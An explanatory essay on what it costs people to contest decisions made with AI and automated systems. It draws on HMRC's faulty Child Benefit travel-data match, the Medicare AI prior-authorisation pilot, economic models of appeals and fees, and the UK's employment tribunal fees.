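# What It Should Cost to Contest an AI System's Decision

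## Automated decisions, their errors and the steps of a challenge

Benefits agencies, health insurers, banks and online platforms use AI and other automated systems to help decide whom to pay, which treatments to cover and which posts to remove. These systems make mistakes. In many of these settings, a person who thinks a decision is wrong can contest it, which means asking someone to review and change it. The review may happen inside the organisation that made the decision (the *operator*), before an outside body such as a tribunal or an ombudsman, or in court.

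Contesting a decision always takes some effort, even when there is no fee. People spend hours on forms, look for documents, need some idea of what went wrong, and sometimes risk money. The size of these burdens and the choice of who bears them affect which mistakes come to light and how hard the operator tries to avoid them.

Often software scores or selects cases and an employee signs the decision. In November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model that picks out claims for its main working-age benefit for review, and the department said that staff would make every decision. The employee's role makes little practical difference to the person who loses the money, who still has to get a refusal reversed that began with a computer's output, but it can matter a great deal in law,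 because the right to contest under Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, depends on how far a machine made the decision.

### One refusal, step by step

In October 2025 Simon Pilbrow received a letter from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority. HMRC also pays Child Benefit, a weekly sum for families living in the UK. It wrote that it had no record of his return from a five-day family holiday in Vienna in 2023 and had stopped his payments. He had flown home through Heathrow. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports his case and those of two other fathers described below.

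The suspicion came from a data match. HMRC gave claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compared them with airline passenger data and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have spent 12 weeks or more abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by parliament's spending watchdog, describes the flaws in this match. Airlines supply the data before departure, so a cancelled trip looked like a real one. The match also left out ferries and trains, so a family that flew out and returned by ferry appeared to have stayed abroad. Between August and October 2025 HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries this way and suspended payment in each. It told the auditors that staff took those decisions, not an automated process. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), a machine-written entry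 in a database of AI incidents, classes the same match as an AI system.

People have to learn of a decision before they can contest it. HMRC stopped child benefit payments at once, gave families a month to answer its letter, and ended the benefit of those who did not. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that advice groups later objected that HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive. Families therefore risked losing the benefit because of a late letter. Others find out only when they arrive for treatment. Tahir's (2026) *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* describes how Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drove two and a half hours to a clinic in February 2026 for a spinal injection. He learned there that Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, now wanted to approve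 it in advance under an AI-assisted pilot. He had to return about a month later, which brought his total driving time to ten hours.

Next the person needs to know the reason for the decision. Pilbrow was fairly lucky, because HMRC gave him a reason he could check against his own memory, and he knew that HMRC's own payroll tax (PAYE) records would refute it by showing him at work in the UK. Many people get less explanation. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an article on contesting government AI systems, mentions opaque decision letters and operators that treat the workings of a system as a trade secret. Someone who cannot tell which fact the system got wrong must guess what to dispute or find an adviser who knows.

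Filing was free, but HMRC sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a form with 73 questions, 27 of them about the claimant's partner. The form in its 2024 pilot had 14 questions. HMRC had never tested the longer version, and had predicted a "small additional" burden for eligible families.

Families then had to gather return tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from the family doctor. Michael Boylan, who had flown to France at Easter and come home by ferry, said his family spent a whole day printing statements and arranging the other papers. He did not expect his overworked doctor ever to write the letter. James Willis, an engineer from Devon, had to find the boarding passes from a trip to his sister's funeral. His two-year-old had not been ill for months, so the child had no recent medical visits to show. Doctors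 and schools had to do some of this work, though they had no stake in the dispute. Pilbrow said he would not collect papers "just because the department made a mistake" and asked for a manager. People drop out at this point, and under HMRC's rules a failure to reply counted against them.

HMRC told Willis by phone that restoring the payments could take up to ten weeks once it had his documents. At the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, that is about £270, which an engineer can do without but some families cannot. The wait was shorter for most people because HMRC began to accept confirmation by telephone. It had closed 76 per cent of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93 per cent by the end of December. Waits can also delay medical treatment. According to a 2026 report from Senator Cantwell's office, answers to requests from the University of Washington's medical system took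 15 to 20 days under the Medicare pilot, up from one day for urgent requests and three for routine ones, and almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections.

The last step is the remedy. HMRC restored and backdated the payments of families it found eligible. It offered compensation only to people who could show loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in all, to 51 people. So Boylan could recover the benefit but was unlikely to be compensated for the day spent at the printer. A family whose evidence HMRC rejected could ask for an internal review, called Mandatory Reconsideration, and then appeal, but each round took more time and paperwork.

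Money was the smallest burden on families. They also needed time and knowledge of how the system worked, and they risked losing the benefit for good or facing a demand to repay it. The same form also burdens some people more than others. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for US government, points out that low-income people often cannot pay a lawyer, and that a challenge takes time away from work or from caring for relatives.

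### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 14,156 of the 23,794 families (59 per cent) as eligible or dropped their cases after a payroll check. Each of these was a *wrong refusal*, in which the operator denies someone what they are due. HMRC had found another 9,010 claimants (38 per cent) ineligible. They had been benefiting from the opposite mistake, a *wrong approval*, which grants someone what they are not due. HMRC estimated that overpaid Child Benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2 per cent of what it spent on the benefit.

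People who are wrongly refused have a reason to contest the decision and usually know the facts that would settle it. People rarely contest a wrongful approval, such as a payment they weren't entitled to, because they have a reason to keep quiet and may not know about the error. A third party may complain if the approval hurts them, as when a platform leaves up a post that defames them. Otherwise the operator has to look for wrongful approvals itself, as HMRC did with its flight data.

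Challenges therefore correct mistakes in one direction. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* discusses the exam grades that algorithms estimated in 2020, when the pandemic closed exam halls. Under individual appeals, pupils whose grades were too low could ask for better ones, but those whose grades were too high would keep them. If richer families appeal more often, and sometimes win when they should lose, appeals could make the grades less accurate.

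Making a decision easier to challenge can also make the outcome less reliable. The auditors thought the standard of evidence had probably dropped once HMRC let people confirm by phone that they lived in the UK. Some of the 59 per cent may have been abroad. The comparable figure was 46 per cent in the pilot, which required documents.

### Why a high reversal rate does not show a high error rate

The *error rate* is the share of all decisions that are wrong, whether or not anyone contests them. The *reversal rate* is the share of contested decisions that reviewers change. The two are easy to confuse but can differ greatly.

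Suppose an agency decides 5,000 claims. It approves 4,000, 50 of them wrongly, and refuses 1,000, 100 of them wrongly. Its error rate is 150 out of 5,000, or 3 per cent, but 10 per cent of its refusals are wrong. If reviewers always get the answer right, the reversal rate depends entirely on who files a challenge.

| Who contests | Challenges | Reversed | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals left standing |
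|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with clear proof (40 wrongly refused, 10 rightly) | 50 | 40 | 80% | 60 |
| Everyone the agency refused | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| Mostly people with weak cases (10 wrongly refused, 190 rightly) | 200 | 10 | 5% | 90 |

The agency made the same decisions in every row. It looks worst in the first, where most challengers had good cases, and much better in the last, even though 90 of its 100 mistakes go uncorrected there. A reversal rate of 80 per cent can come from a careful agency whose challengers mostly had good cases, but it can also come from a careless one. If an agency wrongly refused 800 people out of 1,000, and a random 50 of the 1,000 brought challenges, it would also reverse about 80 per cent of the decisions challenged.

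If the reviewers were right, there were at least as many wrong refusals as reversals. The Detail reported that in HMRC's pilot, appeals overturned around 14 per cent of the cases HMRC had deemed ineligible. The true share of wrong refusals could well be higher, since some people with good cases never appeal.

The error rate also depends on the denominator. HMRC's 14,156 wrong suspensions were 59 per cent of all suspensions, but they affected only 0.2 per cent of the 6.9 million families who receive Child Benefit. Complaints are a poor way to detect such errors. In the autumn of 2025, the number of complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise while HMRC was wrongly stopping thousands of payments. HMRC learned of the problem from claimants' phone calls, and then from the press and members of parliament.

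### Correcting an error and preventing it

In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records before HMRC contacted anyone, and dropped claimants who plainly still worked in the UK. Those staff were not available in time for the full rollout. HMRC thought the check was too hard for the temporary workers it used instead, so it moved the check to the end of the process without formally assessing the risk. When HMRC brought back a simpler version in late October, it cleared 5,327 people whose payments HMRC had already stopped.

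HMRC already held the payroll records that would have prevented those refusals if it had used them earlier. Instead, it used them to correct the refusals after the 5,327 families had gone weeks without money and many had filled in a long form. Earlier use would not have helped everyone, since payroll records don't cover the self-employed. In effect, HMRC saved its own staff time by taking up claimants' time.

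A challenge can correct the decision being contested. It can also prevent later errors, because an operator that expects enough challenges, and loses enough from them, may take more care beforehand. The errors avoided this way are the *deterrence* that a right to challenge produces. An operator that reverses every contested refusal but changes nothing else corrects many errors without any deterrence.

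HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout, compared with £3,200 in compensation. Answering more than 22,500 calls also cost money, but these costs would have done little to deter an agency that looked only at its own budget. From March 2026, HMRC checked payroll records first and no longer suspended payments before people had a chance to reply. Press coverage and questions from parliament did much to bring about these changes, but few people with a single wrong refusal can count on either.

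### What automation changes

A single fault in an automated system may cause a hundred wrong refusals, whereas a hundred wrong refusals by clerks would probably have many causes. HMRC's match, for instance, tended to flag people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland and across the land border, because nobody recorded their return. Landau and colleagues stress that one challenge can therefore expose a fault that affects hundreds of people. The others benefit only if the operator also finds and corrects their cases.

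Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system for unemployment benefits flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and roughly 85 per cent of those flags were wrong, according to Psyche. State staff who worked with the system in the same period made fewer errors, but about 44 per cent of their fraud findings were still wrong.

Reasons also become harder to get. Landau and colleagues list several sources of error: poor training data, software that misstates the law, a wrong fact about the person, an employee who misreads the system's recommendation, or chance in a tool that works by probabilities. The refused person gets the same letter whatever the error, but needs different evidence to challenge each one. A boarding pass can disprove a wrong fact about the person's travel, but it doesn't help against a rule that a programmer coded badly. If the operator has since updated the system without keeping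 a record of the old version, it may be unable to reproduce the decision.

Finally, a refusal now costs the operator very little and sometimes earns it money. In the Medicare pilot that sent Curry home, private companies review requests in six states and can earn up to 20 per cent of the savings from care that Medicare does not pay for (Terzo, 2026, *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*). Two of them turned down 5,944 requests in three months, though that count does not show how many of the refusals were wrong. It became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records, as Cohen (2026) wrote for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*.

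In the pilot, a clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. But if the patient doesn't appeal, the company can keep its share of the savings even if the denial was wrong.

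## How the cost of a challenge decides which errors are corrected and which are prevented

A wrong refusal that nobody contests stays in place. Whether the person contests it depends on what they could win, how likely they are to win it and what the attempt would cost. Economists who study courts combine these in one condition. A person files a challenge if:

chance of winning × stake > cost of filing

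The *stake* is what the person gains if the challenge succeeds. The cost includes any fee plus the money value of the person's hours, postage and travel. For someone with a 50 per cent chance of winning £300, filing pays on average if it costs less than £150. Dividing the cost by the stake gives the chance of success above which filing pays. If filing costs £30, the chance must be above 10 per cent for a person with £300 at stake and above 50 per cent for a person with £60 at stake.

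Few people make this calculation. Some misjudge their chances, and some cannot afford a fee however good their case is. The condition is still useful because it shows whom a cost would deter even if everyone judged their chances well and could afford to pay.

### A thousand refusals

The agency in the earlier example refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Among both the wrongly and the rightly refused, half the people have £200 at stake and half have £2,000. Reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the wrong refusals that reach them and 10 per cent of the right ones. Filing takes £10 worth of effort. We assume for now that people know whether their refusal was wrong.

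If there is no fee, everyone files, because even a person whom the agency rightly refused £200 wins £20 on average for £10 of effort. The reviewers hear 1,000 cases and reverse 170, of which 80 are real corrections and 90 are wrong approvals.

Now suppose the agency charges a flat, non-refundable fee of £170, which brings the total cost of filing to £180. People with £200 at stake gain from filing only if their chance of winning is above 90 per cent, and nobody's is. For people with £2,000 at stake the threshold is 9 per cent, and even those the agency rightly refused have a 10 per cent chance. So all 500 people with large claims file, and nobody else does. The reviewers reverse 85 decisions, only 40 of which were wrong.

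The reversal rate is 17 per cent with or without the fee. The fee removed half of the good cases and half of the bad ones, because it screened people by the size of their claim rather than its merit. A manager who watched only the reversal rate would think nothing had changed, although the number of uncorrected wrong refusals had risen from 20 to 60.

Other flat fees sort people differently:

| Fee | Who files | Cases | Real corrections | Wrong approvals | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals left standing |
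|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 1,000 | 80 | 90 | 17% | 20 |
| £50 | Everyone except those rightly refused £200 | 550 | 80 | 45 | 23% | 20 |
| £170 | Everyone with £2,000 at stake | 500 | 40 | 45 | 17% | 60 |
| £300 | Only those wrongly refused £2,000 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 80% | 60 |

A £50 fee turns away 450 weak cases without losing any real corrections, as supporters of fees hope. The £300 fee produces by far the best reversal rate, and an agency could defend it on cost. It returns £80,000 to people who were due it and pays nothing by mistake, while free filing returns £88,000 but also pays £99,000 to people who were not due it. But the £8,000 of corrections lost under the £300 fee would all have gone to people with small claims, who now have no remedy. The 40 people who do win have each paid £300 to recover money the agency already owed them.

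These results also depend on people knowing how good their case is. Suppose the refusal letters are so vague that nobody can tell, and everyone assumes the average chance of 17 per cent. To someone deciding whether to file, a £200 claim is then worth £34 and a £2,000 claim £340. Even a £25 fee would turn away everyone with a small claim, including all 50 whom the agency wrongly refused. The £50 fee, which did well in the table, would lose half of the real corrections.

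### What the refused person knows

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the main economic argument for letting people challenge decisions at all. He starts from the fact that people who lose a case often know whether the decision was mistaken. If those with a real grievance are the ones who appeal, the higher tribunal has to hear only a small set of cases, many of which will contain errors. That can be cheaper than spending more on every first decision. It would also explain why the losing party, not the higher tribunal, has the right to start an appeal. Simon Pilbrow fits the argument well, since he knew he had come home from Vienna.

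A fee helps if it falls in the right range. In a later exchange, Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, wrote R<sub>c</sub> for what an appeal brings on average if there was an error, R<sub>n</sub> for what it brings if there was none, and c for the cost of appealing. If c is so low that everyone appeals, the state can add a fee f such that:

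R<sub>c</sub> > c + f > R<sub>n</sub>

Then only the victims of errors appeal. If c is so high that nobody does, a subsidy has the same effect.

No single fee separates the good cases from the bad across all 1,000 refusals. For the £200 claims, R<sub>c</sub> is £160 and R<sub>n</sub> is £20, so the fee has to be between £10 and £150. For the £2,000 claims, R<sub>c</sub> is £1,600 and R<sub>n</sub> is £200, so it has to be between £190 and £1,590. A fee of one fifth of the stake would fall within both ranges, at £40 for small claims and £400 for large ones, and exactly the 100 people whom the agency wrongly refused would appeal. But they would still have to know that they were in the right, and half of them would have to find £400 before anyone looked at their case. Shavell's 1995 article deals separately with litigants who differ from one another and with litigants who are unsure whether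 there was an error.

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that Shavell treats judges as "automatons", and Shavell replied. Suppose that a fee deters everyone except victims of errors from appealing. A reviewer who realises this has no need to open the file, since every appellant deserves to win. But once reviewers reverse every decision, a person with a bad £2,000 claim can buy a certain win for £400, so unfounded appeals return. Schwartz doubted that the process would reach a stable outcome. The state cannot solve this by charging more for unfounded appeals, because it cannot identify them until somebody has heard them.

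Shavell answered that procedure should forbid reviewers to draw this inference from the mere fact of an appeal. Schwartz thought that a weak defence, since a reviewer with the case in hand would have every reason to break the rule. Shavell replied that the teachers of civil procedure he had asked thought it would look unseemly for a judge to give the appeal itself as a reason, and that a higher court might overturn the decision for it. That seems a good enough answer for judges who have to publish their reasons. It is less reassuring when the reviewer is an internal team with a backlog, or a tool trained on past reversals, which could pick up the pattern without anyone writing it down as a reason.

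Schwartz's other objection matters more for agencies. Shavell assumes that people choose whether to appeal, but takes the cases that reach the first court as given. In practice, people also choose whether to bring a claim, and fewer would bring a bad one if they expected the first decision to be accurate. Spending on first decisions therefore does more good than Shavell's comparison with appeals accounts for.

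### The costs that challengers put on others

Every challenge also takes up the reviewers' time, and often the other side's, but the person filing has no reason to take that into account. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) gives the example of an appeal that costs the person appealing $40,000, the opponent $30,000 and the court $30,000. A reversal is worth $250,000, so the person appealing will go ahead if the chance of success is above 16 per cent. Once the full $100,000 is counted, the appeal is worth holding only if the chance is above 40 per cent.

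The remedy is a fee equal to the costs that fall on others, which here is $60,000. The person appealing then faces the full $100,000 and stops at 40 per cent. If each review of the 1,000 refusals cost the agency £100, this rule would set the fee at £100. The result would match that of the £50 fee in the table, with 550 cases and no real correction lost.

But if a review cost £170, the same rule would produce the fee that shuts out every small claim. On Shavell's reasoning that would be correct, as long as only the claimant's £200 is at stake. A challenge would cost £180 in total, and an 80 per cent chance of £200 is worth only £160.

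But a reversal may be worth more to other people than to the person who wins it. Shavell was thinking of new precedents and judges who take more care afterwards. With an automated system, the benefit to others can be much more direct. Suppose one software fault caused all 50 of the wrong £200 refusals. A single successful challenge could lead the agency to find the fault and pay out £10,000, but none of the 50 people would file, because each would be risking £180 for an expected £160.

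In such cases Shavell would add a reward for a successful appeal, equal to the reversal's value to society minus its value to the winner. In his example, a reversal worth $150,000 to society and $100,000 to the winner would earn the winner $50,000. Where the winner gains more than society does, Shavell would tax the reversal instead. In the agency's case, a reward of £30 on top of the £200 would be enough to get the 50 people with good small claims to appeal. The 450 with bad claims would appeal only if the reward exceeded £1,600.

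Shavell's calculation counts every reversal as a benefit because reversals tend to correct errors, which is a strong assumption when reviewers make mistakes. With the £100 fee, 45 of the 125 reversals are wrong approvals, and the calculation would count those as gains. He acknowledges that the state would need to know what reversals are worth to the parties and to everybody else, which is hard to find out, and that large fees conflict with the view that access to an appeal is a matter of fairness.

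The paper's main proposal avoids some of this. The appellant could ask the court for a quick look costing $20,000 before a full appeal costing $100,000. In Shavell's example, the quick look shows that the chance of success is either 10 or 90 per cent, and only the promising cases go on. With an initial chance of 50 per cent, a full appeal is worth a net $25,000, while the quick look is worth $42,500 because half of the time it avoids the cost of a full hearing. Cases with an initial chance below 23 per cent should go no further, and those above 69 per cent should go straight to the full appeal. The appellant should choose the route, since they know the case best. Shavell found no legal system that offers this choice. HMRC's payroll check was a similar cheap first look.

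This kind of selection changes reversal rates a great deal. According to figures Shavell collected, US federal courts that have to hear every appeal reverse about 20 per cent of them, while the Supreme Court, which picks its cases, reverses more than 70 per cent.

### How far a decision can stray before anyone objects

So far the refusals have been held constant while the challenges varied, but an agency that knows what a challenge costs can take that into account when it makes the decision. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models a decider who prefers an answer other than the right one, and two opposing parties who can each pay to have the decision corrected. If the right award is D and a challenge costs c, nobody will challenge an award between D − c and D + c, because the correction would be worth less than the challenge costs.

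Suppose the right award is £500 and a challenge costs £180. A decider who wants to pay as little as possible can award £320 without being challenged. If a challenge costs £10, the lowest award that avoids one is £490. Cheaper challenges therefore make decisions more accurate, even for people who never file one. In the simplest version of the model, nobody files, because the decider always awards just enough to avoid a challenge. So an agency that receives no challenges may be very accurate, or it may be underpaying everyone by £180.

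In this version, a full subsidy leads the decider to the right award and costs the state nothing because nobody uses it. The case for a subsidy is weaker once Shavell drops the assumption that the decider can predict who will appeal. Some people then appeal, which uses up resources, and subsidising them may cost more than it achieves. The decider's award falls between the one it prefers and the right one, and moves closer to the right one as the penalty for being reversed rises.

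When a claim is either paid in full or refused, the cost of a challenge determines the smallest refusal worth contesting. If filing is free, a person with an 80 per cent chance of winning will contest any refusal above £12.50. The £170 fee raises that threshold to £225, and the agency can refuse smaller claims without facing a challenge. Clerks could exploit this too, but software can treat small claims differently from large ones at almost no cost, if someone sets it up to do so.

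Another variant of the model closely fits benefits agencies. Shavell's example is the US Social Security Administration, where in effect only the claimant can appeal. Nobody challenges an award that is too generous, however large the error and however cheap it is to file, so agencies also need random checks. In Shavell's comparison, the drawback of checks is that they cost money even when every decision is correct, whereas the mere possibility of a challenge can deter errors.

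Reviewers who reject small cases to save money weaken the threat of appeal. In one of Shavell's numerical examples, the right award is 10 and the decider would prefer to give 2. Challenging the award costs 1, 2 or 3, depending on the person, and the decider knows only how common each cost is. If reviewers must hear every appeal, the decider awards 8, and one person in ten appeals. If they may reject appeals that would cost the two sides more than the correction is worth, the decider awards only about 6.5. Each rejection makes sense on its own, but the decider awards less because it expects some appeals to be rejected.

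### Whether the first decider takes more care or less

The threat of a challenge might also make the first decider lazier. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, built a model of criminal courts in which a judge dislikes two things: causing a wrong verdict, and being overturned. Call the first dislike A and the second Z. Without appeals, every mistake costs the judge A. If appeals correct a share q of the mistakes, a mistake costs the judge, on average:

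(1 − q) × A + q × Z

Suppose a judge loses 100 from a mistake that stands (A) and 20 from one that is corrected (Z), and appeals correct 80 per cent of mistakes. The judge's average loss from a mistake falls from 100 to 36, which gives the judge less reason to work hard. If Z is 200, the average loss rises to 180. The judges who relax are therefore those who care most about the outcome and least about their reputation. In the full model, a judge's effort also affects how many people commit crimes, and appeals can raise or lower the overall number of errors. The three economists suggest that better judges at the first stage, or more of them, might be preferable to appeals, even if they cost more.

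Eberhard Feess and Roee Sarel compare a judge whose decisions can be appealed to someone typing on a phone that makes a loud noise each time it auto-corrects a word. Some people would type more carelessly because the phone fixes most mistakes, and others more carefully because the boss can hear the noise. In their 2015 draft, *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, Feess and Sarel object that the result of Chopard and colleagues would favour appointing judges who do not care whether they are right. They trace this result to two assumptions, that nobody ever appeals against a correct decision and that the first judge's work does not affect the accuracy of the appeal. In common-law countries, the appeal court relies on the facts that the trial judge gathered, so careless work makes the appeal less accurate too. If effort at the first stage improves the appeal at least as much as it improves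 the first decision, all judges in their model work harder when appeals exist. Judges are more tempted to rely on the higher court to fix their mistakes where it starts afresh, as in many civil-law systems.

*Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* (Feess and Sarel, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played the judges. They put in more effort when a reversal cost them something and when their effort made the appeal more accurate. Concern for other people also raised effort. The participants were not real judges or insurers, but the result counts against the simple prediction that conscientious people will slack off.

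Evidence from a real court points the same way, with some qualifications. In *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?*, Berlemann and Christmann (2014) studied 377 appealable judgments from a civil court in Hamburg, of which the losing side appealed 139. They first estimated how likely each case was to be appealed, based mainly on whether the defendant had a lawyer and how long the correspondence was. A rise of ten percentage points in the predicted chance of an appeal was associated with about 73 more words of legal reasoning, against an average of 819, and with proceedings about three weeks longer.

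The two economists allowed for the complexity of a case by counting the words in the judge's summary of the facts. That is a rough measure, and a defendant with a lawyer and a thick file gives any judge more to answer. Longer judgments are also not necessarily better. The economists stress that if judges put more effort into the cases they expect to see appealed, they put less into the others. The sum in dispute did not help to predict who appealed, although the filing condition suggests it would. German court and lawyers' fees rise with the sum in dispute, which may be part of the reason.

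*Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) shows how appeals can favour the stronger party even when the judge has no preference between the two sides. In its model, the loser can look for mistakes in the judgment, which is easier for the stronger party. If the judge cares less about avoiding a reversal than about reaching the right outcome, the judge works less hard than without appeals and relies on the loser to find errors. If the judge cares more about avoiding a reversal, the judge works harder but decides doubtful cases in favour of the stronger party, whose appeal would be more likely to succeed. *Rent Seeking and Bias in Appeals Systems* (Friehe and Wohlschlegel, 2019) also finds that the possibility of an appeal raises the favourite's chance of winning, because the favourite has more reason to put effort into the first round. An insurer that dreaded reversals might likewise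 approve doubtful claims from people with lawyers and refuse similar claims from everyone else.

### Does an operator mind being reversed?

All of these models assume that a decider wants the right outcome, dislikes being reversed, or at least has something to lose. This is plausible for judges, because a reversal is embarrassing and may send the case back to them. Judges also gain nothing when the loser fails to recover money, whereas an insurer or a benefits agency keeps whatever it does not pay out.

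If the agency approves one of the £200 claims, it pays £200. If it wrongly refuses the claim and filing a challenge is free, it pays only when the reviewers reverse the decision, which they do 80 per cent of the time, so it pays £160 on average. The wrong refusal is therefore cheaper unless handling the challenge costs the agency more than £40. On a £2,000 claim, the saving before handling costs is £400. Even an honest agency that asked whether extra checks before a refusal would pay for themselves would find that they would not. A reversal that only restores what was due costs the operator too little to make it careful.

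The Medicare pilot has the same weakness. A contractor that loses an appeal forfeits its share of the savings, but it would not have earned that share by approving the treatment either, so it loses nothing by refusing first apart from the work of the appeal.

An operator can nevertheless have other reasons to fear a successful challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that an institution may lose public trust or face liability when an error is discovered, and that some institutions may therefore prefer to mask their errors. Making operators pay more when they are found wrong could lead them to hide more errors as well as take more care. Vague letters would be an easy way to hide them, since in the example of the 1,000 refusals, people who could not judge their own chances gave up their small claims at a fee of £25.

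Some operators want to know whether their algorithm makes the right decisions. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) observes that appeals are one way to find out, and that reviewing a sample of cases more intensively is another. An agency trying to improve its software can learn from every reversal, but a fee that deters appeals takes that information away. With a £170 fee, none of the 50 wrong £200 refusals would reach a reviewer on appeal.

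The fee also changes the agency's finances. The agency owes £110,000 to the 100 people it wrongly refused, and it keeps £22,000 of that if filing is free and £30,000 if filing costs £170. If the fees go to the agency and not to an independent tribunal, it also collects £85,000 from the 500 people who challenge its decisions.

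## Filing fees: what happened when tribunals charged

Between July 2013 and July 2017 the British government charged workers a fee to take an employer to an employment tribunal. Filing had been free since 1964. These tribunals hear disputes over unpaid wages, dismissal and discrimination, and they are the only place workers can enforce most employment rights. The claimants were in much the same position as people refused by an automated system. Each had one dispute, often over a small sum, with an organisation that knew more about the decision than they did. In the example of the 1,000 refusals, a flat fee of £170 shut out small claims whatever their merit. The tribunal fees show whether this happens in practice.

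### The fees and the fall in claims

For a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, a worker paid £160 to file and £230 before the hearing, or £390 in total. Claims for unfair dismissal, equal pay or discrimination, which usually take more of a tribunal's time, cost £1,200 in total. The fees did not depend on the sum in dispute, so a worker owed £300 paid as much as one owed £3,000. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)* (2017), the judgment that ended the scheme, records that the government's lawyers could not explain how the amounts were set.

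Poorer workers could apply for a waiver, which the rules called remission. A single person without children paid nothing if they had less than £3,000 in savings and earned less than £1,085 a month before tax. Above that income, they paid £5 towards the fee for every extra £10 they earned a month. Anyone with £3,000 or more in savings paid in full, whatever their income, and a partner's savings counted too.

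Claims fell by about 70 per cent and stayed low. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, gives 53,844 individual claims in the year before the fees and 16,895 in the third year after. *Vexatious Claims*, a study by the Oxford economist Adams and the Oxford lawyer Prassl, reports that the Ministry of Justice had expected 31,863 to 33,816 a year. The ministry later estimated that a better economy would have reduced claims by only about 8 per cent.

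In 2014, at about the same time, a new rule required workers to contact Acas, the state conciliation service, before filing, which might have settled some disputes early. But that rule stayed in force when the fees ended, and individual claims then doubled, from 1,424 a month to 2,842. Wage claims more than tripled. Ford (2018), a barrister who had argued against the fees in court, cites these official figures in *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law*.

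Claims for small sums fell the most. In a survey, many judges said they no longer heard any money claims. Before the fees, 34 per cent of successful race discrimination claims brought in less than £3,000. By 2015–16 only 8 per cent did, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760. Awards rose because most people with smaller claims had stopped bringing them, not because tribunals had become more generous.

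### What a claim was worth

Adams and Prassl explain this with a slightly fuller version of the filing condition. If p is the chance of winning, B the award, C<sub>w</sub> the cost of bringing a claim that succeeds and C<sub>l</sub> the cost of bringing one that fails, a claim is worth, on average:

p × (B − C<sub>w</sub>) + (1 − p) × (−C<sub>l</sub>)

Losing costs more than winning because a tribunal could order a defeated employer to repay the worker's fee.

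Suppose a worker has a 70 per cent chance of winning £600, about the median award for unpaid wages in the data that Adams and Prassl used. A win would entitle the worker to £990, including the fee. But employers paid only 56 per cent of wage awards in full. If we count the others as unpaid, the worker can expect 0.7 × 0.56 × £990, or £388, in return for a fee of £390, an average loss of £2 before counting time spent on the case. Before the fees, the same claim was worth £235.

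Adams and Prassl applied their formula to the awards that winning claimants had reported in an official survey. They valued the claimants' time at the minimum wage and allowed for employers who did not pay. Even if every claimant had started with a 90 per cent chance of success, 46 per cent of the successful wage claims and more than 20 per cent of the successful unfair dismissal claims would not have been worth the money under the new rules. At the success rates that tribunals recorded, the shares rose to over 51 per cent and 35 per cent.

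Their estimate includes the claimants' time, so the fees may not account for all of these losses. It is otherwise cautious, because it assumes that tribunals always ordered the employer to repay a winner's fee, that no employer went bankrupt and that workers did not mind taking risks. To allow for people's dislike of risk, Adams and Prassl borrowed the test that the government used to decide which civil cases deserved legal aid. The test required the likely damages to be twice the likely costs if the chance of winning was 60 to 80 per cent, and four times the costs if it was 50 to 60 per cent. If workers had followed that test, wage claims would have fallen by 59 per cent and unfair dismissal claims by 43 per cent, which is closer to the real drop.

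Employers could make the same calculation. Some put off negotiating to see whether the worker would pay the hearing fee. One part-time judge said his law firm was telling employers that they now ran much less risk of a claim if they refused to pay, or ignored, former staff who asked for unpaid wages. Shavell's model predicts this effect, since it implies that a decider can underpay by as much as a challenge costs. The government had hoped that fees would encourage early settlement, but the share of claims settled through Acas fell from 33 per cent before the fees to 8 per cent in 2014–15, then rose to 31 per cent a year later.

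### Did the fees keep out weak claims?

Claimants won less often after tribunals began charging fees, although they should have won more often if the fees had mainly deterred people with bad cases. According to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, 11 per cent of claims succeeded at a hearing in 2012–13 and 7 per cent failed there, while the rest ended in other ways, such as a settlement. In the last three months of 2015, 6 per cent succeeded and 6 per cent failed. Claimants therefore won about 61 per cent of hearings before the fees and half of them afterwards. Adams and Prassl report that tribunals struck out or dismissed 15 per cent of claims before the fees and 25 per cent in the year to mid-2014.

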